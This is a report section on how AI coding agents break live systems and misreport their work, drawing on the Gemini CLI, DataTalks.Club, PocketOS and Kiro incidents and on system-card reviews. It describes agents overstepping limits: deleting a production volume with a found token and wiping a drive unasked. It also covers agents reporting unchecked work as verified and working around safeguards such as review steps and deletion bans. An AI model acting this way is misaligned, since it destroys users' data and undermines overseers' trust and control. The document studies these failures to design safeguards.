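Some faults have no separate signal that anyone can measure. For these, the agent needs a better rule for what to do when a change has no visible effect. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on engineering design teaches a version of one-at-a-time testing in which you keep a change if the result improves and undo it if the result gets worse, but this doesn't cover results that stay the same. If the agent keeps the changes that seem harmless in such cases, it fixes the ticket shop in two steps. But it also accumulates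 changes that may be useless, or whose harm the remaining fault conceals. The agent has to log them all, and someone should test after the recovery which ones the system needs. The agent shouldn't keep a change with no visible effect if it is risky or hard to reverse.

Streaming and BoltDB could each slow updates at Roblox, and turning off streaming helped visibly only while a healthy machine was leader. If one of the slow machines had been leader at 15:51, the engineers might have seen no improvement and turned streaming back on, even though it was one of the causes. This is speculation, but Roblox did see the same slowness under some leaders after turning streaming off.

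It is unclear how often an agent would undo a correct repair because it saw no improvement. The partial repairs in *Incident-Arena* don't show this, since most of the agents that made them declared the job done and stopped.

### The objection from experimental design

Statisticians have criticised one-at-a-time testing for decades, largely because it misses interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of changes. George Box illustrates this with a rabbit hutch in *Do Interactions Matter?* (1989). The hutch produces no young when it is empty or holds only a doe or only a buck. An experimenter who tries one animal at a time might conclude that rabbits can't be bred this way, but putting both in the hutch produces eight young. The pattern is the same as in the ticket shop.

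Box's industrial example comes from SKF, which makes ball bearings. Its engineers tested two settings each for heat treatment, cage design and outer ring shape, in every combination. Changing the heat treatment and the ring together made the bearing last five times as long. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades without finding this, and Box thought this was probably because they had tested one change at a time.

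The alternative is to vary several things at once in a balanced pattern, so that each setting appears in the same number of trials. For seven possible changes, a standard plan uses eight trials and estimates each effect with a quarter of the variance of one-at-a-time testing. It would also handle the two-fault problem, because every pair of changes appears together in two of the eight trials. If two of the seven candidate repairs are needed and none of the others does harm, those two trials will restore the service.

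Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, compared one-at-a-time testing with a balanced plan in simulations, using data from 27 published experiments that had tested every combination. Their one-at-a-time method was adaptive: it kept the best settings found so far and tested each new change on top of them. It achieved larger average improvements than the balanced plan when random error was less than a quarter of the size of the effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of them. The method can do well despite strong interactions, the usual argument against it, because each test includes any interaction between the new change and those already kept.

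Frey and colleagues measured how much a design improved, which is closer to the aim of incident response than estimating every effect precisely. Their balanced plan also helps more to explain the improvement, so it could be useful on a copy of the system after the outage. It is riskier on the live system, because every trial after the starting point changes four of the seven settings at once and customers experience the bad combinations. An agent that changes one setting at a time and keeps harmless changes would also find the two needed repairs within seven steps, and each step would add only one new risk.

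The simulations are not direct evidence about outages, though. They used physical products and processes such as spray coatings, and an average over such systems is a poor guide to a service that stays completely broken until every fault is fixed. One-at-a-time testing works better for an outage with large, clear effects than for an intermittent fault, where random variation can hide a real improvement.

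### Several mitigations at once

In a severe outage, waiting for each result can do more harm than losing track of which measure worked. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, accept that engineers may decide to bypass standard procedures if everything is broken, but they want the risk of a mitigation to match the severity of the outage. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky way of shedding load that caused a cascade of further failures instead of ending the outage.

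In an invented example of the trade-off, a team has three mitigations that each take ten minutes to settle. Each independently has a 40% chance of restoring service, a 50% chance of having no effect and a 10% chance of doing harm that keeps the service down until someone removes the mitigation.

| Time elapsed | Service restored, all three at once | Service restored, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
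| 10 minutes | 60% | 40% |
| 20 minutes | 60% | 64% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 78% |

Applying all three mitigations together works if at least one fixes the problem and none does harm, which has a probability of 0.9³ - 0.5³, or about 60%. The team that applies them one at a time removes any harmful change immediately, and within 20 minutes it has the higher chance of recovery. This comparison is a little unfair to the team that applies all three together, because it could start removing them after ten minutes. If none of the three could do harm, applying them together would give a 78% chance of recovery in the first ten minutes, and there would be little reason to wait. Combining mitigations is therefore most reasonable when the team has tested each one beforehand, can reverse it quickly and knows that they affect separate parts of the system.

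A team can also save time by preparing several repairs without applying them yet. Google's *Incident Response* describes an outage in which customers in Europe could not create new Kubernetes clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The commander assigned people to two repairs in parallel, while a third engineer looked for a simpler fix and found that the clusters were fetching a corrupt copy of a file that Google had stored. A colleague deleted the copy at 11:59, and errors fell to zero within 12 minutes. Google's main regret was that the team had no quick, general mitigation to use while it searched for the cause.

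Once several measures applied together have restored service, the team can go back to changing one thing at a time by removing the measures one by one for a small share of traffic. If errors return, the team restores the last measure it removed. If they don't, that measure may have been unnecessary, or another may still be preventing the same errors, so the team should be able to restore the removed measure until the full system has run without it under heavy load.

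## How Gemini CLI lost a user's files after one failed command

Changing one thing at a time works only if the engineer knows whether each change took place. In July 2025, Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer, tried to create a folder, then ran commands to move a user's files into it without confirming that the folder existed. Afterward it could find neither the folder nor the files, and it told the user that it had permanently lost his data. The files were apparently still on his disk, in the top-level folder of the C: drive.

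The user was working in a folder he had set up for experiments, so little was at stake. No service was down and nobody was in a hurry. But the case is simple enough to show exactly where an agent's understanding of a system can stop matching the system's actual state.

### The commands

The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, was trying out AI coding tools. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the existing files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". He later deleted his write-up, but a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage includes the main commands and much of what the agent wrote.

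The agent first found that it could not rename the folder it was in. It proposed to create a new folder and move the files there, which was a sensible way around the problem. It then ran two commands:

1. `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` creates a folder. The two dots mean "one level up", which should have put the new folder on Gupta's Desktop.
2. `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` moves every file in the current folder to the new one. The asterisk covers files but not subfolders.

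The agent treated the first command as a success and never checked that the new folder existed. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, drawing on the transcript, reports that after the second command the agent did check the original folder, saw no files there and declared this stage complete. The subfolders were still there, and the agent went on to move them separately.

Gupta couldn't find the new folder, so he asked the agent to undo its changes. The agent looked for the folder, which it had treated as successfully created, and found nothing. It told him that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty. It also wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and called the failure irreversible.

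The agent had searched only one part of the disk, so "I cannot find your files" was accurate, but "I have lost your data" was a guess. Like the ticket shop's agent with its memory theory, it tried to undo the damage based on a false belief about what its earlier steps had done.

### Did the files overwrite each other?

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeats the explanation in Gupta's write-up. The `mkdir` command failed and the agent didn't notice. If the destination is an existing folder, the Windows `move` command puts the file inside it. If nothing with that name exists, `move` renames the file to that name. Files sent one after another to a missing folder could therefore all receive the same name, each replacing the one before.

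Suppose the folder held three files, notes.txt, plan.txt and budget.txt, and the agent moved them one at a time with no prompt to confirm before replacing a file. The table compares what the agent believed with this explanation and with what Gupta apparently found later.

| Step | What the agent believed | Disk if the files overwrote each other | Disk if the files went to the C: drive's top level |
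|---|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | The Desktop has an empty new folder | No new folder | No new folder on the Desktop |
| Move notes.txt | The folder holds the notes | A file named "anuraag_xyz project" holds the notes | The notes are on C: |
| Move plan.txt | The folder holds the notes and the plan | That file now holds the plan, and the notes are gone | The notes and the plan are on C: |
| Move budget.txt | The folder holds all three | That file now holds the budget, and the plan is gone too | All three are on C: |
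| List the original folder | It is empty, so the move worked | It is empty | It is empty |

As the last row shows, the agent's one check was useless because the original folder would be empty whether the move had worked, destroyed two files or sent all three to the wrong place.

Gupta's files were probably not overwritten, although this can happen when a script moves files one by one. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and that AI had helped him write the analysis. Several people in the frontpage discussion pointed out that the Microsoft page he cited does not describe the behaviour he claimed.

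Commenters also disputed that the files had overwritten one another. The agent used a single command to move all the files, and two commenters said that Windows refuses such a command when the destination doesn't exist, with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third said that Windows creates the missing folder instead. The files wouldn't replace one another in either case. Windows also normally asks before it replaces a file, except when the command runs from a batch script. Finally, overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, but the agent's output showed no such file.

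The strongest evidence is a follow-up that Gupta reportedly posted on his own bug report. A commenter quotes him as saying he had found the files "in the C:\ root upon a deeper search" and apologising for the alarm. He said the agent's responses, and later analysis by Gemini and by Anthropic's Claude, had misled him. He still considered the bug valid, though much less severe.

Nobody has established how the files got there. One commenter suggested, apparently before learning of the follow-up, that `mkdir` worked but the two dots pointed to an unexpected location, so the folder and the files both ended up in the wrong place. That would fit what Gupta found. It would also mean that Windows had run the "failed" command successfully, and that the agent's real mistake was about which directory it was working in.

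Some accounts still repeat the original story despite the correction. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes permanent deletion, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* refers to destroyed data. Even Vanlightly, who had read the transcript, concluded that the moves deleted the files one by one. A transcript can show which commands an agent ran and what it wrote about them, but someone had to search the disk to find out where the files went.

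### Reading the state back

WinBuzzer says the missing step was a "read-after-write" check, in which the agent runs a separate command to confirm that a change worked before doing anything that depends on it. Here, the agent could have listed the contents of the Desktop straight after `mkdir`, which would probably have taken less than a second. It would have found no new folder and could have stopped with every file still in its original place.

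The check would have needed to use the Desktop's full path, starting from the C: drive. If the two dots ("..") led to the wrong place, a check that reused them would have looked in that same place and found the new, empty folder the agent expected.

| Check after `mkdir` | If Windows created no folder | If Windows created the folder in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Read the exit code | Should report failure | Reports success |
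| List `..\anuraag_xyz project` | Finds no folder | Finds an empty folder |
| List the Desktop by its full address | Finds no new folder | Finds no new folder |

Only the last check works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the assumption that might be wrong. For the same reason, DOE wants a second person to inspect a valve without watching the operator turn it.

An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and zero normally means success. An agent should stop to investigate an unexpected failure code, but an exit code shows only whether the program carried out the command as it interpreted it. A commenter on frontpage demonstrated this on Linux by moving one file to a folder that did not exist. The command renamed the file instead and returned zero, which would have misled anyone who had meant to put the file in a folder.

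Exit codes can also raise false alarms. `mkdir` reports a failure if the folder already exists, even though the agent may only need the folder to be there. Exit codes can miss failures too, because many shells (the programs that interpret typed commands) return only the last command's code when an agent joins several commands on one line.

The absence of an error message is even weaker evidence that a command worked. The command may have done something other than what the agent intended, or the error message may never have reached the model. In the same discussion, a user of coding agents reports seeing tools that did not tell the model whether a command had failed, and others that cut off so much of the output that it became useless.

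The agent should also list the destination after the move and check that notes.txt, plan.txt and budget.txt are there with their original sizes. For important files, it is safer to copy them first, compare the copies with the originals and only then delete the originals. If the copies go to the wrong place, the user still has the originals.

It would also help if the agent ended the destination with a backslash, because Windows would then treat the destination as a folder. When one commenter tried this with a missing folder, Windows moved nothing and returned an error saying it could not find the path. This prevents accidental renaming, but it wouldn't help if the folder existed in the wrong place.

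Checks of this kind only work if the agent can see what it changes. Gemini CLI repeatedly wrote that it could see and interact with only the files inside the project folder, yet its `move` command had just sent files outside it. A tool that lets an agent write to a place should also let it read that place, or else block the write. Gupta had asked for a change that extended beyond the project folder, so the agent could reasonably have told him at the start that it wouldn't be able to confirm the result.

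### Changes to Gemini CLI

Google had not replied to Mashable by the time the news site published its story, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. There is no public record of a specific fix for Gupta's bug, but Gemini CLI has changed since. According to its earlier documentation, it ran Windows commands through `cmd.exe`, the traditional Windows command program, and started in the project folder by default. Later versions use PowerShell, a newer command program.

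According to Gemini CLI's official documentation page *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, the tool now returns the command, the folder it ran in, its output and error text, and the exit code. Knowing the folder as well as the exit code is useful because a command can succeed in the wrong place if it starts in the wrong folder. But these details only describe how the command ran, so the agent has to run another command to find out what is on the disk. Google has since announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that it is replacing Gemini CLI with a new product built for several agents working together.

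### When the check comes too late

Reading back limits a mistake to one step, but the user still needs a way to undo that step. Other users gave two contrasting examples in the frontpage discussion. In one, Claude was supposed to remove an unused function but deleted the whole file containing it. It noticed at once and ran an undo command. The user thought it was the wrong command for the job, but it worked because he had told Claude to save a version of the project after every command.

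In the other, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, damaged a file while editing it. It decided to delete the file and rewrite it from memory, but it no longer had enough of the original text to do so. Copilot can easily undo one step of file changes, but the user also tries to save a version of the project before letting it edit anything.

Vanlightly doubts that an agent in Gemini's position should attempt its own recovery, since the confusion that caused the damage also affects the repair. He recommends preparing for recovery outside the agent, with read-only backups, stored versions of the data and a journal that records each operation before it happens. A journal would have been most useful to Gupta if it recorded the full path of each destination. One that only copied the agent's commands would have repeated the two dots, which would not have helped him find his files.

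Some commands can destroy everything before the agent checks the result. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, describes such a case in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The agent successfully moved a folder to another drive, as he had asked. It then tried, without being asked, to delete the old, now empty folder, but it got the quotation marks wrong, and the command instructed Windows to delete everything on the C: drive. The command removed about 200 gigabytes, and he had to reinstall Windows.

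In that case, reading back the result of the move would have shown nothing wrong and given the agent no reason to stop. It would have been more useful to check the delete command before running it. The agent, or preferably a separate program, could have worked out which folder Windows would delete and blocked the command unless it was the one the user had named.

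## How coding agents deleted production data at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS

In early 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two organisations. At DataTalks.Club, which runs free data engineering courses, the agent deleted the database at the end of a clean-up that had gone wrong over about an hour. At PocketOS, a small software company, the agent deleted the data in its first attempt at a repair. Both organisations recovered only because their hosting providers held copies that the customers couldn't see.

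### A missing record at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, kept two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores on a platform hosted on Amazon Web Services (AWS). He managed the platform with Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that creates and deletes databases, networks and other cloud resources to match a written configuration.

Terraform uses a state file to record which cloud resources exist. According to HashiCorp's documentation page *State*, the file links each entry in the configuration to a real resource, and Terraform uses it to decide what to change. Terraform updates the file from the real infrastructure before each operation, but it looks up only the resources already listed in the file. If the file is missing, Terraform has nothing to look up and plans to create everything from scratch.

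In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new project's website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's Terraform project because sharing a private network would save $5 to $10 a month.

He began installing the changes at about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, on a new laptop. He thought the state file was in shared online storage, but it was on his old computer. The agent ran `terraform plan`, which lists the proposed changes, and then `terraform apply`, which makes them. In a later Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had set the agent to skip permission requests, so it was already creating them while he was still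 wondering about the number. He stopped it partway, but it had already created some duplicate resources alongside the live system.

Grigorev then told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he says he also told it not to touch production, the live system that students used, and to show him the list first. Neither account mentions him reviewing a list. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them.

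Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the real state file, and copied the archive to the new laptop. He thought the clean-up was finished, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that its state file had replaced the current one.

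Some duplicates were still hard to delete, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. It argued that Terraform had created these resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let the command run. The course site stopped loading at around 11 p.m. The command had deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers.

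The agent's argument would have been sound before the archive arrived:

| State file in the working folder | Resources it lists | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| The one from the new laptop | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| The one from the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

If the old file fully replaced the new one, the command could no longer remove the remaining duplicates, because the old file did not list them.

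### The checks that would have caught it

Each step had a sensible reason behind it, and for each one a short check would probably have exposed the mistake.

| Step | Why it looked reasonable | What it assumed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the new site to the existing project | It saved money and reused a familiar setup | Mistakes on the new site would not reach the course platform | Work out what a single `terraform destroy` could delete |
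| Apply the plan on the new laptop | Grigorev had often run the same commands | The state file was in shared storage | Compare the hundred planned resources with the expected five or six before applying |
| Delete the duplicates individually | It appeared to leave production alone | The agent could tell duplicates from originals | Compare the deletion list with the old state file |
| Unpack the archive | The old record would help with the comparison | Unpacking would not change anything in use | Unpack it in a separate folder, then check which state file Terraform is using |
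| Run `terraform destroy` | Terraform had created the duplicates | The state file still listed only duplicates | Preview the deletions |

A single command, `terraform plan -destroy`, previews what `terraform destroy` would do, according to HashiCorp's documentation. With the old state file in place, the preview would have listed the live database.

Someone would still have had to read the list. Grigorev probably would have, since he spotted the suspicious list of new resources earlier that evening, though he didn't stop the agent in time. In his timeline he calls the destructive step an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform did not ask for confirmation. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that users can make Claude Code ask before certain actions, but some prefer to give it more freedom to save time. Anthropic had not answered her request for comment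 by publication.

Grigorev saw the destroy command before it ran, but asking him to approve it wasn't enough because he also needed to see which resources it would delete. He knew what the archive contained, but not that the agent had unpacked it into the working folder. After unpacking it, the agent went on as if the state file still described the duplicates. Grigorev told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run destroy, because he knows what that does.

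The clean-up wasn't urgent either. Until the final command, the course platform was working and the duplicates were mainly an unnecessary expense. Waiting until morning would have done little harm, so a check was worth the delay. Retrieving the old state file before deleting anything would also have been safer, because that file was the best available list of what belonged to production.

### The backups and the recovery

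Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the backups had also disappeared from his account.

Grigorev told Rootly that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups, but this is only partly right. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, manual backups survive, and whoever deletes the database can choose to keep the automatic ones. Grigorev's automatic backups were probably deleted because of a default setting in Terraform. An engineer writes in GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* that Terraform deletes automatic backups along with the database unless someone changes that setting. This fits AWS support's explanation to Grigorev that the request was to delete everything.

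AWS's website adds two safeguards against deleting a database by mistake. Databases created there have deletion protection on by default, and anyone deleting a database there has to type "delete me". Grigorev had created his database through Terraform, and he turned on deletion protection only after the incident.

Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) that he couldn't see. AWS restored it to his account 24 hours after the deletion, and he used it to rebuild the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

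Grigorev reports no permanent loss, but he doesn't say how old the snapshot was. If it was the 2 a.m. backup, it would have lacked any work students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. He also could not have counted on getting the snapshot back, because AWS tells customers only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after a deletion request.

While he waited, he began adding safeguards:

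- He moved the state file to shared online storage, so that it no longer depends on one laptop.
- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.
- He set up backups that Terraform does not manage, in storage that keeps earlier versions of deleted files.
- He automated a nightly test that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. Building the copy takes 20 to 30 minutes, and he keeps it until the next night's copy is ready.
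- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

The nightly test addresses a weakness he had not noticed, because he had never fully tested restoring a backup. He later also moved the new site to its own Terraform project, as the agent had first suggested. But he kept both projects in one AWS account because he thought separate accounts would be too much work for one person.

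### A single request at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The company lost data on 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026). Its founder, Crane, wrote his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day, before he had recovered the data.

Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a mismatch in its credentials, the keys that give a program access to a service. Without asking, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It searched for a token (a key for sending commands to Railway) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume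 with one request, which Crane says took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production database.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It wrote this explanation after the fact, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the rule was about git, a tool for storing versions of code, and not about databases. Crane thinks such written instructions are only advice, and that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits.

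The volume's backups appeared to be gone too, and the latest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect their cars, but his clients had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping the clients reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay came before the restoration started. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that the recovery was apparently complete, and that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part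 in the incident.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but requests from programs went through an older route that deleted volumes immediately. That route also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway kept separate disaster copies at another site. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay had been extended to requests from programs. Railway now delays deletion of the backups too.

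Railway's staff already knew that this type of request deleted volumes without a delay. On 13 April, a customer was trying to repair a database that would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer used the same type of request to delete one of them, and chose the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. The reply did not mention the disaster copies.

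Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict Railway's tokens. Crane says that the tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But none of the options he lists, apart from a system for outside apps, restricts a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If PocketOS had needed the token for its production domains, restricting it to production might still have left the database exposed.

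Abdelwahab also says that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. He gives no data for this, and PocketOS is not an example, because a single request did all the damage. DataTalks.Club is a better example, although Grigorev kept going too.

### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Amazon had a similar dispute over an outage linked to Kiro, its own AI coding tool. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, according to a Reuters summary, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

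Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their AWS spending, in one region, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this second outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

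The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment and the engineer's excessive permissions could have allowed it. A person or an ordinary script with the same access could have caused the same outage, as Amazon says, but its statement doesn't address whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment. The published accounts don't say what Kiro was trying to repair or what it did first, so the outage is weak evidence about error compounding.

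Amazon's response supports the case for stricter access controls. It made peer review mandatory for production access, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that even Amazon's own Kiro users did not always have colleagues review the tool's output. The Kiro team also restricts the agent it uses on live incidents.

### Protection before an irreversible action

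DataTalks.Club had several chances to inspect the system and stop. PocketOS had none because, as far as Crane's account shows, the agent had changed nothing before it deleted the volume. The same safeguards would therefore have helped the two organisations to different degrees.

| Safeguard | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Check the result of each step | Would have revealed the replaced state file | Too late, because the first change was the deletion |
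| Preview the deletion | Would have listed the live database | Might have shown that the volume held production data |
| Keep the agent's access away from production | The agent could not have reached the course platform | The agent could not have deleted the volume |
| Block or delay deletion | AWS would have refused to delete the database, though not the rest of the platform | PocketOS could have cancelled within 48 hours |
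| Keep a separate backup | Grigorev could have restored the data without AWS's help | PocketOS could have avoided going back three months |

Restricting access offers the most protection because it limits which services and data the agent can harm, even when the agent is badly mistaken about the system. The restriction has to apply to the agent's own credentials and to any others it can find. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in staging, but nothing stopped it from using a token that worked everywhere.

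Blocking particular commands is a weaker protection than denying the agent permission to delete files. Grigorev told Rootly about a social media post in which a user had barred Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from using a common deletion command. The agent reportedly wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. The anecdote is second-hand, but the weakness is real, since there are many ways to delete a file and a filter has to block all of them. An agent without permission to delete the file would fail whichever method it tried.

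Blocking an agent from changing production also stops it from making repairs, so a team that wants automatic repairs has to allow some changes. The team can still block the few changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting databases and backups. STRATUS, which reverses failed repairs, also depends on the agent taking reversible actions.

Deletion protection is useful when the agent needs broad access for other reasons. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting prevents Terraform from deleting a resource. HashiCorp warns that removing the resource's entry from the configuration also removes this protection, so Terraform then deletes the real resource. AWS's own deletion protection would still block that deletion, but anyone with sufficient permissions can turn it off with one command, so the agent's credentials should not include permission to do so.

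A delay before deletion prevents data loss only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. The founders of DataTalks.Club and PocketOS noticed quickly because their services stopped working. A company that lost an archive it opens once a year might easily fail to notice within 48 hours.

The delay can also confuse an agent that checks its own work. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user deleted a volume, saw it still on the list and concluded that the deletion had failed. The user tried again several times, including by attaching the volume to new services, before Railway explained that it was already in the 48-hour waiting period. No harm resulted, but an agent in the same position might look for a more drastic way to delete the volume. The user suggested that Railway's success message say that the volume is queued for deletion and how long Railway will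 keep it.

Separate backups protect the data even if every other safeguard fails, as long as the agent cannot delete them. They do not prevent an outage, and a nightly backup can be missing almost a full day of work. Grigorev's new backups are outside Terraform, so another `terraform destroy` should not delete them, but they would be safer in an account for which the agent has no credentials.

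## Why an agent's own account of its work is a weak check

Backups and restricted access limit the damage from a wrong repair, but someone still has to find out whether the repair worked. The easiest way is to ask the agent that made it, but agents can answer confidently without checking. Records of Anthropic employees working with Claude include many such answers, some about live systems. A second checker helps only if it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first.

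### Two explanations and one test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's tests and known weaknesses, includes a conversation with an employee who was simplifying a program that runs agents. The program added some results to an agent's conversation as user messages and followed each with a dummy reply, "Acknowledged." The employee wanted to know whether the dummy reply was necessary. It would be if Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs send messages to Claude, rejected two user messages in a row.

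The model first answered that the API accepts consecutive user messages, and that the dummy reply was probably there to help with caching. It then called its caching explanation "a reach" and said that user and assistant messages must alternate. It was relying on its memory of an outdated line of documentation. When the employee asked for a test, the model sent two user messages in a row, first through a software library and then directly to the API, which accepted them both times.

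The model's first answer was correct, although its reason was a guess. It then reasoned further and switched to a wrong answer. A single request could settle the question, but more reasoning couldn't because the problem was the model's memory.

In another session, the same model reported that a training run had reached 100% of its target. The user doubted this, so the model looked again. It had mistaken the target for the progress so far. The loss, which measures a model's errors during training, was also too high for a finished run.

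That session also shows that self-review has some value. The model was writing a tutorial, and the user twice asked it to check its facts. In one of these checks, it found four more errors, including a function it had invented. But the user found more mistakes afterwards.

Anthropic picked these excerpts from internal reports of problems, so they give no idea of how often such mistakes happen.

### The review of 886 sessions

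For its Claude Mythos 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic sampled 886 sessions in which staff used a nearly final version of the model for their daily work. Claude screened the transcripts with two prompts, one for issues that were "unambiguously a problem" and seemed fixable, and the other for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped similar issues and published the sizes of five groups.

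| Group | Count | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| States an unverified guess as fact | 41 | Reported a release as healthy while errors accumulated |
| Reports work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | Called a rebuilt revenue report "verified end-to-end" without running it, and it failed at once |
| Works around a block instead of stopping | 9 | Tried to list a person as the author of its code to avoid a second review |
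| Ignores an instruction or a required step | 4 | Built a screenshot tool that could have disrupted a video meeting, though its notes named a safer tool |
| Invents details it never observed | 3 | Reported a security flaw on the basis of a test it never ran |

Anthropic also labelled the examples with six failure patterns: circumventing a safeguard, fabrication, skipping an easy check, reckless action, repeating a mistake after a correction, and not following instructions. These labels overlap, and the counts are for the five groups, not the six patterns.

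The example from the largest group resembles an incident repair. An employee switched on a change to a live service and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude reported that the first six minutes looked healthy, and an hour later it still saw no reason to turn the change off. But it had searched the logs for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under different names.

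Once the incident was obvious, Claude underestimated its size by a factor of about 20. It counted between 37,000 and 54,000 affected requests, when the real number was around a million. It missed requests that hung until someone gave up or until they hit a one-hour limit, because those requests never produced the log entry it was counting.

Claude also blamed the change for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before it. A subagent, a separate copy of Claude that gathers information for the main one, had included the alert in its findings, and Claude repeated the claim without comparing the times. Claude counted three times during the review when the user's doubts exposed a mistake.

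### How far to trust the counts

The largest group makes up 4.6% of the sample. With a sample of this size, chance alone gives a range of roughly 3% to 6%. The screening adds more uncertainty, because Claude could miss real problems or flag harmless ones:

real cases = flagged cases × (share of flags that are correct) ÷ (share of real cases that the screening finds)

If three quarters of the flags were correct and the screening found half of the real cases, the sample would contain about 62 real cases, or 7%. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the flags were correct or what share of the real cases the screening found.

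The screening probably missed many cases. It looked only for clear problems, so it would tend to miss claims that were doubtful but not plainly wrong. It also relied on transcripts, where a false claim is often visible only because someone challenged it later. If nobody had noticed the incident after the release, the transcript would have shown a search that found no errors, followed by a report that all was well.

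The 4.6% figure is a share of sessions. The share of statements could be much smaller, because one session can contain hundreds of them, and the release session ran to at least 482 turns. But the rate per session matters more to someone who delegates a long repair, because one false "healthy" can end the search for a fault.

The counts are therefore better for ranking problems than for estimating how often they occur. Unverified guesses were more than twice as common as the next group, so moderate screening errors probably would not reverse the order. Anthropic's staff also know the model unusually well, so the rate among other users could differ.

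### Later models in 2026

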